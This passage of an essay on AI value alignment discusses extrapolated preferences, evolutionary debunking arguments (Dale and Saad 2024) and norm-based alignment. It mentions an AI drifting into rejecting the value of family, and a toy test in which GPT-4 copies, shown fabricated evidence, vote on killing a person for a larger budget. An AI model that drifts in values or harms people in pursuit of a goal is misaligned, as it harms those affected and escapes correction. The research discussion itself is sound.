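Some writers on long-term risks doubt that everyone's values would improve with reflection, and worry most about malevolence and ideological fanaticism. Many people who enjoy cruelty may wish they didn't, and extrapolation would then remove the enjoyment, as it removed Fred's hatred. But others regard empathy as a weakness and would like less of it. More information needn't change the mind of a sadist who wants his victims to suffer, because he already knows that they do.

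Fanatics present a different problem, because their values include views about reflection. Imagine Pavel, a man whose sect teaches that doubt is a sin and that unbelievers deserve to suffer. He suspects that if he spent a year among outsiders and read their books he would leave, and he takes this as a reason to stay away from them. If an AI extrapolates what he would want after such a year, it may arrive at the values of a tolerant man whom Pavel would despise. If it lets him choose what the extrapolation takes into account, as Yudkowsky's clause about extrapolating "as we wish" seems to, he will leave out the books and stay in the sect.

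Either prediction could be accurate. They answer different questions about Pavel, and no further fact about him would settle which question an AI should ask. An observer who believes Pavel has a good true self will say that the tolerant Pavel is the real one. Most readers would prefer an AI to act on the tolerant Pavel's wishes. They may be right, but their reason is that tolerance is better, and the actual Pavel has not endorsed tolerance.

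Long and careful thought doesn't guarantee a kind conclusion. Thomas Aquinas held that the blessed in heaven see the sufferings of the damned, and that this adds to their happiness. An optimist can answer that Aquinas relied on beliefs about hell that better information would correct. That reply works against many cruel doctrines, because they usually depend on false claims about the people they condemn, but it doesn't apply to someone who wants the suffering for its own sake.

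### Doubts about the observer's own standard

People who ask whether others' considered values would be good usually take their own standard of good for granted. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, discuss arguments that call that standard into question. The premises of an evolutionary debunking argument are that natural selection shaped some of our values and that it doesn't track moral truth. The conclusion is that we aren't justified in holding those values.

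A case adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce illustrates the reasoning. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true (one species does grow there), but you have lost your reason for holding it.

Some of these arguments have narrow targets, such as egoism, the wish for retribution or the belief that humans matter more than other animals, while the broadest target all our moral beliefs. Dale and Saad call the arguments' standing "extremely controversial" and don't rely on the arguments being sound. They argue that anyone who aligns an AI with idealised preferences must expect the arguments to matter, because well-informed people might change their values in response.

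That makes it harder to predict what people would endorse if they knew more, because they would then know where their values came from. Natural selection surely helped make Ruth love her own children more than other people's. Suppose she learned this, thought about it for a long time, and stopped favouring them. Some observers would see moral growth, and others would think she had talked herself out of one of the best things about her. Dale and Saad describe a similar risk in an AI. If developers taught the AI to reject prejudice against other species because that prejudice grew out of tribal feeling, the AI might also reject the importance of friends and family on the same grounds.

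Experts disagree about how much such arguments should change our minds, so a developer can't just collect the right responses and train a model on them. Dale and Saad recommend that an AI err on the side of changing its values too little, and that people be able to correct it. They also suggest giving power to a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only with a high level of agreement.

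In their toy example, three copies of GPT-4 play a utilitarian, a deontologist and a believer in common-sense morality. They are given made-up evidence that debunks the belief that premature death is bad, and then vote on whether to kill someone in exchange for a slightly larger budget. They aren't told that the person is fictional. One vote against is enough to prevent the killing.

This is a reasonable precaution because it depends on the members going wrong in different ways, not on any member's values being good. But three copies of one model may go wrong in the same way, just as adding raters doesn't help if they all share the belief that the true self is good. Dale and Saad also acknowledge that the design suits situations where doing nothing is fairly safe, which excludes driving on a motorway.

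### Agreeing on norms instead

A developer who no longer trusts any of these predictions could stop making them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with norms that suit their social roles and that the people affected have negotiated. An AI with a narrow job would follow standards for that job, and a general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. They want many AI systems with different standards instead of one that serves humanity's combined preferences.

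They argue in part that developers who add up people's preferences confuse those preferences with judgements about norms. A football fan may badly want her team to win and still think that the referee should be impartial. An AI referee designed from the fans' preferences would favour the team with the most supporters. If the designer instead asked the fans what a referee should do, they would probably agree that it should be impartial.

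This approach depends much less on people's considered values being good. Even a cruel man has reason to accept a norm against helping anyone commit torture, since he could be the victim. An AI that follows norms can also avoid having to decide what someone is like deep down. Similarly, in many countries a competent adult may refuse medical treatment, and her doctor must respect the refusal whether or not he thinks it expresses her real values.

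Ruth and other users might agree that a video app should ask about bedtimes during the day, stick to the answer that night, and let people change it the next morning. Under that norm, the app treats her the same whether she chooses 11 p.m. or 1 a.m. Nobody has to predict her considered view, and a designer who disapproves of late nights has little chance to act on that view.

Other norms would again require the AI to predict what a person values. Many people would say, for example, that a good assistant serves a person's considered interests and ignores her passing whims. An AI that followed this norm would have to work out Ruth's considered interests, and could read its own values into her as easily as before. So the negotiators would need to say what the assistant should do when it doesn't know those interests, and how sure it must be before it acts on a guess.

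A real agreement is evidence of what the people who made it accept, but it may reflect their bargaining power, and it can be unjust to anyone who wasn't there. In Yudkowsky's example, the conscious beings most affected by the rule about torture wouldn't exist when the others agreed on it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a group of approaches that includes contractualism, some versions of which are based on what people could reasonably accept rather than what they have accepted. This gives absent people some protection, but somebody has to judge what they could accept, and a negotiator who thinks that all reasonable people share his values will find it easy to agree on their behalf. Ruth's children, for example, are affected by how tired she is at breakfast but are too young to negotiate, and whoever speaks for them may be as certain as Ruth's sister is.
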